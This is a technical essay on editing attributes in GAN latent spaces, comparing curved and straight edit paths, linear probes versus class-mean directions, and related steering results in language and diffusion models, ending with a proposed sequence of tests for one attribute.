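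Aoshima and Matsubara measured how much attribute scores changed when they reversed the order of two StyleGAN2 edits. With WarpedGANSpace, reversing the order of age and gender edits changed the age score by 11.4 per cent and the gender score by 6.6 per cent. With their learned coordinates, both changes were below 0.4 per cent, which they attributed to rounding and numerical error.

Edits that give the same result in any order can still be entangled. Edits along fixed vectors always give the same result in any order, but ageing a face along one can still add glasses. Aoshima and Matsubara's results for age edits in StyleGAN2 also show this. In the table, 100 means that another attribute changed as much as it would in a deliberate edit of that attribute of standard size.

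| Method | Gender | Skin colour | Fringe | Head tilt | Head turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 59 | 37 | 63 | 41 | 61 |
| WarpedGANSpace | 51 | 63 | 111 | 59 | 23 |
| Learned coordinates | 80 | 45 | 137 | 60 | 37 |

For age, the straight path had smaller side effects than the learned coordinates on four of the five attributes and a larger one on the fifth, head turn. The learned coordinates did better overall. Across all six edited attributes, they had one side effect above 90, while WarpedGANSpace had six and the straight paths had at least three.

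Learned coordinates also preserved identity better. The average loss of identity over the six edits was 16.1 per cent with learned coordinates, 24.5 per cent with WarpedGANSpace and 24.9 per cent with straight paths. (The paper's averages are a fifth higher, apparently because the sum of six numbers was divided by five.) WarpedGANSpace's paths were curved but lost about as much identity as straight ones, so curvature alone does not preserve identity.

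### Ageing a child into an old person

If ageing consists of different changes at different times of life, a curved path should help most when the age gap is large. Huang, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Nonlinear Latent Transformation for Conditional Face Editing* with their method, AdaTrans, which normally edits a face in five steps. At each step, a network takes the current code and the wanted attributes, and outputs a direction and a step length between 0 and 1. The training loss rewards the right attributes in the final picture and penalises large moves. It also penalises codes that are improbable under a separate model of the distribution of ordinary codes, which helps keep faces realistic.

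The hardest test was turning children under 10 into people over 70 and the reverse. AdaTrans preserved identity and other attributes better than InterFaceGAN, StyleFlow and the latent transformer. In the examples shown, it aged a child without adding glasses, and kept an old person's glasses when making the person a child. But StyleFlow and the latent transformer also use position-dependent directions, so AdaTrans's advantage over them must come from something else, such as its training losses or its extra steps.

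Huang and colleagues also trained versions with a maximum of one, five and ten steps, and more steps gave better results when changing ordinary attributes. The one-step version learns a single straight move for each face, and that move is shorter than 1 unit, so its worse results could be due to the path being straight, short or both. A fairer test of curvature would let the one-step version take a step as long as the other versions' whole paths.

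### Does a win for a curved path mean that the attribute is curved?

A curved method can outperform a probe direction even if every attribute score is perfectly linear. Suppose the age score is w₁ and the glasses score is w₂, but the age probe is slightly off and gives the direction (0.96, 0.28). Raising the age score by 3 along this direction also raises the glasses score by 0.875. A curved method trained with a penalty on changes in the glasses score could learn to move every code along (1, 0), which leaves the glasses score unchanged. It would then outperform the probe direction, but a fixed vector trained with the same penalty would do equally well.

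Most of the curved methods above that use labels protect other attributes, either with such a penalty or in another way, but InterFaceGAN's support vector machine does not. The latent transformer paper acknowledges this difference. Subtracting other probe directions makes the baseline fairer, but it depends on those probes being accurate, whereas Khrulkov and colleagues' loss uses classifiers applied to the generated image.

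A path may also need to bend for reasons unrelated to the shape of the attribute's boundary. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) notes that straight paths can pass through regions where codes are improbable, and that some researchers used curved paths to avoid them. In a 512-dimensional standard normal distribution, for example, nearly all random codes lie about 22.6 units from the origin, but the point halfway between two of them is typically only 16 units away, where almost no random codes lie. A curved path that stays about 22.6 units from the origin avoids this region.

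Comparing the curved method with the fixed vector that Khrulkov and colleagues trained with their own loss separates these explanations better than comparing it with a support vector machine. They used the fixed vector again in a survey of StyleGAN2 edits to faces and outdoor scenes. The 21 participants saw an original image and two edited versions, and chose which version changed the target attribute better and which better preserved the original's identity. They could also choose neither. The survey covered 13 face attributes and 32 scene attributes, with about 1,000 responses. The table shows the curved method's lead in percentage points.

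| Images | Compared with | Better attribute change | Better preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | InterFaceGAN | +34 | +4 |
| Faces | Fixed vector, same loss | +10 | +5 |
| Outdoor scenes | InterFaceGAN | +47 | −20 |
| Outdoor scenes | Fixed vector, same loss | +48 | +31 |

For faces, the curved method leads InterFaceGAN by 34 points in changing the attribute, but leads a straight baseline trained with the same loss by only 10. The two figures come from separate comparisons, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that most of the advantage over InterFaceGAN came from better training. The curved method's leads of 4 and 5 points in preservation could be due to chance.

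For outdoor scenes, the better loss did not narrow the gap between the straight baseline and the curved method. When Khrulkov and colleagues tried to add lush vegetation, the straight edits often only made existing surfaces greener, while the curved ones added trees and grass. InterFaceGAN appeared to preserve the scenes best, but this is misleading because its edits often made no visible change.

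This agrees with their view that straight edits are enough for decent face editing but not for every kind of image. Some face attributes may still need a curved path. Both straight methods had the most trouble with the same four attributes, including wavy and grey hair. However, InterFaceGAN matched the curved method for smiling and bushy eyebrows.

Khrulkov and colleagues also tried to measure an attribute's complexity from the matrix A in its learned equation. A's singular values measure how strongly it stretches codes in different directions. The team divided these values by their sum and calculated the entropy of the result, which is higher when A's effect is spread over more directions. The ranking of face attributes by entropy had a correlation of about 0.41 with their ranking by how much the curved method improved on InterFaceGAN. If this covers the 13 attributes in the survey, a correlation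 at least that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in six.

High entropy doesn't guarantee a curved path either. If A multiplies every number in the code by the same amount, its entropy is as high as possible, but every path is a straight line towards or away from a single point. Measuring how far the learned paths deviate from straight lines would be more direct.

### Two comparisons that favour straight paths

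Jahanian and colleagues compared straight and curved paths for changes that need no human labels, such as zooming, shifting and recolouring. They mostly used BigGAN, a generator trained on 1,000 categories of photographs. They made the training targets with ordinary image editing. For zooming, they enlarged a generated picture and trained a path so that the generator's output matched the enlargement as closely as possible. The straight path used one vector for all categories. The curved path used a two-layer network that moved the code in small steps, four or five of which covered the same range.

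The straight paths worked about as well as the curved ones. In the zooming examples, the straight path didn't zoom as far as the target, but its pictures looked more realistic. Jahanian and colleagues suggested that a straight path prevents the edit from matching the target so closely that the image stops looking believable. They inferred that the generator had learned to make these changes roughly linear without being trained to. Both kinds of path had the same objective, which makes this a fairer comparison than most, but zooming and recolouring are different from ageing a face, so the result may not carry over to edits of that kind.

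The training photographs also limited what any path could do. A direction that turned red sports cars blue failed to recolour fire engines, nearly all of which are red in those photographs. Across categories, both straight and curved paths could generally change a property more if it varied more in the training photographs. When an edit stops working, the generator may be unable to make the required picture, in which case curving the path won't help.

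Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, chose directions by examining the generator around each code. They made a small change to each of the code's 512 numbers in turn and recorded the effect on the features they wanted to change and on those they wanted to keep. Then they looked for directions d that gave a large value of

(d · A_c d) / (d · A_f d)

where the numerator measures the change in the features to vary and the denominator the change in the features to hold fixed. When some directions left the fixed features nearly unchanged, they searched among those for the ones that changed the other features most. They could either continue in the first direction they found or repeat the calculation after each step, which produces a curved path.

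Recomputing the direction helped with features that take many numbers to describe. Balakrishnan and colleagues represented identity with 512 numbers from a face recognition network, and hairstyle with the colours of the pixels in the hair region. In tests with 50 starting faces, curved paths preserved identity better than straight ones for the same amount of change in hairstyle or facial geometry. Both kinds of path began with directions from the same calculation, so this is good evidence that the codes for one person's face form a curved region.

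For age, head pose, smile and gender, the curved paths of Balakrishnan and colleagues usually worked about as well as ordinary linear directions corrected by subtraction, but they failed more often, especially for gender. This comparison relied on example pictures rather than scores. Balakrishnan and colleagues attributed the failures to the fact that small changes to a code often have almost no effect on a nearly yes-or-no attribute. The local gradient is then close to zero and mostly noise, so it is a poor guide to where the boundary lies. A linear probe avoids this problem because it finds its direction by comparing faces on both sides of the boundary.

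## What a probe's success or failure shows about the generator

When a linear probe for age is accurate, it is tempting to conclude that the generator makes faces older by moving along the probe direction. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. A linear probe predicts the attribute from latent codes that played no part in training it.
2. So the code carries the attribute linearly.
3. So the generator produces the attribute by means of the probe direction.
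4. So the direction explains the attribute.

Fitting a probe measures only how accurately it predicts the attribute's label. High accuracy shows that the latent code carries the attribute linearly, in the limited sense that some weighted sum of the code's numbers rises and falls with the label. Claims about what produces or explains the attribute need other evidence, because fitting a probe doesn't involve changing a code and looking at the new image.

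The weighted sum may also track a different attribute that correlates with the label. For example, a probe for Attractive might track gender. Testing the probe on women alone would reveal this, because a probe that detected only gender would give all of them the same answer.

### The code already determines the picture

Apart from the fine details that the noise inputs control, the latent code determines StyleGAN's picture completely. The attribute score is therefore essentially a function of the code,

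f(w) = C(G(w))

where G is the generator and C is the image classifier. A flexible enough probe could copy both networks and reproduce the score almost exactly. With enough training examples, a nonlinear probe can therefore in principle recover any visible attribute, even if the generator arranges it very awkwardly. Its success says little about how the feature is organised.

A probe learns to imitate part of a generator, which is easiest to see in Z. Suppose two teams train generators separately and feed both the same z, which gives two unrelated faces. One probe could learn to predict from z whether the first face smiles, and another could do the same for the second. The 512 random numbers in z had nothing to do with smiling until the generators were trained.

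Probes are more informative for networks that take pictures as input than for generators. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs may discard the colour of the background in its early layers, and then no probe on the later layers can recover it. A probe that does recover the colour shows that the network kept it. A generator's code comes before the picture, so it has no earlier information to lose. Codes found by inversion are an exception because they are computed from an existing photograph. If an encoder fails to reproduce someone's glasses, the code may no longer match the photograph's label.

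A probe's accuracy is more informative when considered alongside the probe's size and the number of examples it needs. If a small network reaches high accuracy from a few hundred codes, the attribute must depend on the code in a fairly simple way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this by the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the codes. The message gets longer if the probe is complicated or needs many examples. Comparing a linear with a nonlinear probe on the same labels is a cruder version of the same idea.

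A linear probe's failure never shows that a feature is absent. If a generator produced glasses whenever w₁ and w₂ had the same sign, every hyperplane would be poor at separating faces with glasses from those without, even if the glasses looked perfect. One has to look at the generator's images to find out whether it produces glasses. If none of 10,000 random faces has them, the generator probably produces them less than 0.03 per cent of the time. This estimate applies only to codes sampled in the usual way, since Abdal and colleagues produced images of cats with a face generator by searching W+.

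### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe can also get good results by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test for this. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from the vector. They also built a control task by giving every distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. These random labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

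| Probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task with random labels. Their nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its small advantage on the real task may come from memorising words. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Selectivity could similarly change comparisons between probes in W and W+.

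Control tasks don't transfer directly to randomly generated faces, because these faces don't recur as words do. If each face got its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of held-out faces. CelebA, however, has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, so one could give every celebrity a random label, train a probe on some of each person's photographs and test it on the rest. If the probe did well, it could recognise individuals, and some of its accuracy for Young or Attractive might come from memorising each person's label. Putting all of a person's photographs in either the training set or the test set would prevent this.

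Researchers disagree about how much a control task proves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language because each word must keep one random label, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe was the least selective on the control task, but other experiments suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore more useful as a warning that a probe is very flexible than as a correction to subtract from its accuracy.

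A different baseline fits the same kind of probe to something simpler than the latent code. Nitzan and colleagues fitted hyperplanes to the raw pixels of photographs and to their top 30 principal components. Distances from the hyperplane in StyleGAN's latent space predicted better than either baseline in every experiment that compared them. This is decent evidence that the generator arranges these features more simply than the pixels do, which a probe's accuracy alone would not show.

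### Predicting an attribute and producing it

Even a perfect probe can have the wrong direction for editing. Suppose codes have two numbers,

w₁ = age + d and w₂ = d

where d is some other feature, say the brightness of the lighting, that varies independently of age. The difference w₁ − w₂ is exactly the age, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). But w₂ contains no information about age. The probe gives it a large weight only to cancel the lighting in w₁. If a face ages and the lighting stays the same, the code moves by (1, 0).

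Adding (1, −1) to a code raises the age by 2 and lowers the brightness by 1. The brightness changes even though the labels are perfect, both features are linear, and old faces are no darker than young ones in the sample. Shen and colleagues' subtraction would prevent this change, because removing the brightness probe (0, 1) from the age probe leaves a multiple of (1, 0). But using it requires knowing that brightness is the problem and having a probe for it.

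The example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In brain recordings, one channel might pick up both a brain signal and the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. A surgeon who read the classifier's weights as a map of where the signal is could cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the direction in which the signal moves the data a pattern. In another of their examples, two groups differ only in the first of two numbers, so the pattern is (1, 0), but the best classifier's filter is (1, 2), which is 63 degrees away.

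A filter n can be converted into a pattern a with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the code's numbers vary and how they vary together:

a = Σn / (n · Σn)

If age and d each have variance 1, then w₁ has variance 2, w₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. So Σ(1, −1) = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), as expected.

The argument needs some care when applied to a generator. Brain activity causes the recorded numbers, whereas a generator's numbers cause the picture. Both (1, −1) and (1, 0) really do make the face older, and they differ in what else they change. Take another attribute with the linear score m · w. Moving the code by a changes this score by

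m · a = (m · Σn) / (n · Σn)

which is the covariance of the two attributes' scores divided by the variance of the age score. An edit along the pattern therefore leaves every linear attribute that is uncorrelated with age unchanged. If older faces tend to have higher glasses scores, it raises the glasses score at the average rate found among the generator's own faces. An edit along the probe direction instead preserves attributes whose directions are at right angles to it, whether or not they are correlated with age. In Z the numbers are independent and have equal variance, so the filter and the pattern point the same way. In W they can differ.

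A probe can predict an attribute perfectly even if moving a code along the probe's direction doesn't change the image. Suppose the mapping network always makes w₂ equal to w₁, and the synthesis network uses only w₁ to draw age. A probe that used only w₂ would predict age correctly every time, but adding its direction, (0, 1), to a code would not change the image. Most fitting methods would divide the weight between the two numbers, so a complete failure is unlikely. Partial failures seem plausible in W, where the codes fill a thin region and many of their numbers vary together.

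Similar failures occur in language models when researchers steer them by adding a direction to the network's internal numbers as it generates text. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), probes could detect which of three types of behaviour a model was showing. For two of the types, steering along single probe directions did no better than steering along random ones, and the sample for the third was too small to tell. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a direction that predicted a model's behaviour significantly better than chance, yet removing it had no effect. In another model, removing a direction with a more accurate probe did have an effect. Mediocre probes may therefore explain some cases where a direction predicts a behaviour but does not affect it.

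### The difference of class means

For yes-or-no labels, the pattern is the average code of the faces with the attribute minus the average code of the faces without it. In the age example, the old and young groups have the same average brightness, so the difference of their means is a multiple of (1, 0).

Unlike a probe direction, the difference between the group means gives the same edit in W and S. If each style is s = Aw + c, the difference in S is A times the difference in W, so adding the S difference to s produces the same picture as adding the W difference to w.

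Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two kinds of vector inside image classifiers. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed single parts of computer-drawn birds. Because they had each image with and without the change, they knew exactly how the change shifted the network's activations. At all 13 layers they tested, the difference of means was closer to the true shift than the support vector machine's weights were. The support vector machine, which is designed to separate the two groups, did that better.

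Which vector works better for steering language models has now had a careful test. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried a whole range of vectors,

n(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (mean with the concept − mean without it)

where Σ is the covariance within each group and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the vector is close to the best classifier, and with a very large λ it is the difference of means. For the brain-recording example with weights (1, 2), the formula gives (0.15 + λ, 0.30). This vector is 63 degrees from the difference of means at λ = 0 and 22 degrees from it when λ equals the average variance, 0.585.

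Sadeghi and Becker tested vectors for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They compared the vectors' steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that no vector would look better merely because it disturbed the model more. The best probes scored a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, against 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a vector between the two did better than either. Much of that gain disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

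*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a probe separated two kinds of internal state perfectly, but steering along its direction reduced a model's average tool use only to 1.235. Steering along the difference of means reduced it to 0.235, and steering along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels gave 1.755.

These results make the difference of means a sensible vector to try in W, but they come from other kinds of network. Doubinsky and colleagues did use class means in StyleGAN, but only with balanced samples. *Everything is There in Latent Space* (2022) works in W+ with pairs of images, one with the attribute and one without. It subtracts the codes within each pair and finds the direction that best fits all the differences. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding such a direction, worked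 better than averaging the differences because a few unusual pairs affected it less.

The main weakness of class means is that their difference reflects every attribute that differs between the groups, so the sample should be balanced for the attributes one wants to preserve. Class means are also noisy in small samples. Suppose age has a perfectly straight direction in Z and we split random codes into older and younger halves. With 1,000 codes, the true difference between the means has a length of 1.60, but the random errors in the other 511 directions combine to a length of about 1.43, so the estimated vector is typically 42 degrees off. With 100,000 codes, it is about 5 degrees off.

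### When does a direction explain an attribute?

A vector may reliably make faces look older without explaining what makes a face look old. It might combine wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, and one edit along it wouldn't show which of them mattered. A better explanation would identify the separate visible changes and show the effect of each on how old the face looks.

*Explaining in Style* (2021) does this for the decisions of image classifiers. Its method, StylEx, trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with an encoder so that the pair can reproduce photographs. The generator also receives the classifier's output for each photograph, and training penalises reproductions that the classifier scores differently from the original. The generator is then more likely to draw the details the classifier relies on.

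A search then looks for style values that change the classifier's decision. It raises and lowers each value in many images, measures the change in the classifier's raw output, and picks the value with the largest average effect. It then removes the images in which that change has a large effect and repeats the process on the rest. The search ignores a value if raising and lowering it both push the output towards the same class on average. The explanation could therefore omit an attribute that matters to the classifier if the classifier's output peaks at intermediate values of that attribute.

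In the first of two user studies, people watched two animations of one style value changing, then picked which of two more showed the same change, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers compared StylEx with the style channels chosen by Wu and colleagues' method. They also measured how often changing up to ten style values reversed the classifier's decision on 1,000 images, and repeated this with StylEx's search on a generator trained without the classifier. The user study did not cover wild cats or retinas.

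| Classifier | Users correct: StylEx (%) | Users correct: Wu and colleagues (%) | Decisions reversed: StylEx (%) | Decisions reversed: no classifier in training (%) | Decisions reversed: Wu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 98.3 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 16.9 |
| Perceived gender | 96.0 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 14.3 |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.6 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 58.2 | 14.6 |
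| Cat or dog | 93.3 | 65.0 | 25.0 | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| Species of wild cat | – | – | 66.7 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Retinal disease | – | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the other study, different users described each change in one to four words. For all but one of StylEx's style values, all the descriptions shared a word. With Wu and colleagues' method, this was true of fewer than half. So StylEx's changes are visible, consistent and easy to name. Neither study tested whether seeing the changes helps people predict the classifier's output for a new picture.

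For faces, the generator trained without the classifier did almost as well as the full system. Changing up to ten of its style values reversed the age classification for 93 per cent of faces, although Wu and colleagues had found no single channel for "young". For retinas, the generator trained without the classifier produced only images of healthy eyes. This is much better evidence that the generator lacks the disease feature than a failed probe would be.

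StylEx explains the classifier, and the StylEx paper stresses that changing the classifier's output need not change the true label. Every user used the word "glasses" to describe the style value that had the largest effect on perceived age. Putting glasses on someone doesn't make them older, so this classifier seems to rely partly on a shortcut. This makes it more plausible that a similar bias explains why adding glasses raised the age score in Shen and colleagues' experiments, though they used a different classifier.

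In a medical follow-up, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a panel of technical, medical and social experts reviewed the features that StylEx found in eye photographs and chest X-rays. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* notes that the study was not designed to infer causality. Changing a picture can show what causes a classifier's answer, but not the cause of a disease.

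### Are these problems peculiar to GANs?

Language models also have curved features. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), the average internal states for the days of the week lie along a curve. Steering along the curve from Tuesday to Friday moved the model's answers through Wednesday and Thursday, while steering in a straight line made them jump between days that aren't neighbours. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a model's estimate of the distribution behind a list of numbers. Moving in a straight line from the state for an average of 300 towards the state for 700 changed the estimated average but also made the estimated spread too wide. Similarly, editing a face in a GAN to look older can add glasses. A path along the curve kept the estimated spread nearly constant. Both straight vectors were differences of means,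 so using class means doesn't avoid the problems caused by curvature. The tasks were simple and artificial, and the results don't show how common such curves are.

Diffusion models have no single code like w, because they build a picture over many steps. Editing the noisy image directly usually gives unwanted results, according to *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (2025), and *SCALEX* (2025) notes that some methods have to recompute their edits at every step. Other parts of these models do have fixed directions. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found them by principal component analysis in the narrowest layer of the denoising network, called h-space. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025)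 calculates directions for age, gender and smile from the network's weights and applies the same directions to every face. *ELROND* (2026) adds a fixed vector to the numbers that represent one word of the prompt.

Reports differ on how cleanly such edits work. *FLUID* (2025) describes h-space as linear and disentangled, but Haas and colleagues also developed directions specific to each image. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) shows edits for "young" that alter other features, attributes this to non-orthogonal directions, and replaces them with an editing network. The StyleGAN results suggest that making the directions orthogonal would not have solved the problem alone. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) first transforms a related kind of model into a space where its generation process is linear, then edits faces using class means. Linear directions and unwanted changes therefore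 both occur outside GANs.

### A sequence of tests for one attribute

No single experiment can support all four steps of the usual reasoning. Each of the following tests supports a different claim, using age in W as the example.

1. **Compare a linear and a nonlinear probe.** Fit both to the same labels for 100,000 random codes, including faces with middling scores, and test them on 20,000 others. If both are accurate and the linear probe does nearly as well, the classifier's boundary is close to flat. A clear gap means that it is curved. If both do badly, the labels may be poor or the boundary too complicated for either probe, and nothing follows about whether the generator can draw old faces.

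2. **Plot the score against distance from the hyperplane.** A straight line supports the claim that apparent age rises evenly with distance, on average, among the generator's own faces. If the line bends but keeps rising, only the order is right. If the score rises and then falls, a linear scale is the wrong description. This test still concerns prediction, because it doesn't change any face.

3. **Edit many starting codes and re-score the pictures.** Take 1,000 faces of all apparent ages and move each one along the probe direction and, separately, along the difference of class means. If nearly every face looks older, the vector produces age. If the faces also change by similar amounts, one vector works equally well for all of them. The share of faces that look younger should be reported too.

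4. **Re-score the bystander attributes.** Compare the vectors at strengths that change apparent age by the same amount, and measure the size of every other change. A clean result supports the claim that the edit leaves the tested attributes alone. It says nothing about attributes that nobody scored, so people should also look at the pictures.

5. **Repeat the edits over longer distances and in reverse.** This gives the range over which the earlier results hold. If a face looks wrong after a very long edit, shorter edits along the same vector may still be good.

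6. **Use a random direction as a control.** Some faces are so close to the classifier's boundary that almost any push will change their label. Sadeghi and Becker found the same with language models. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 per cent more of the questions they had got wrong with little certainty, measured in percentage points, but random directions with the same side effect also added 1 to 9 points. In W, a vector of 512 independent random numbers would be a poor control, because it points largely out of the region that codes occupy. It is fairer to divide the codes into two random groups, subtract their means and scale the result to the length of the age vector. If the age vector changes apparent age much more than many such controls do, the effect comes from its direction and not merely from moving the code.
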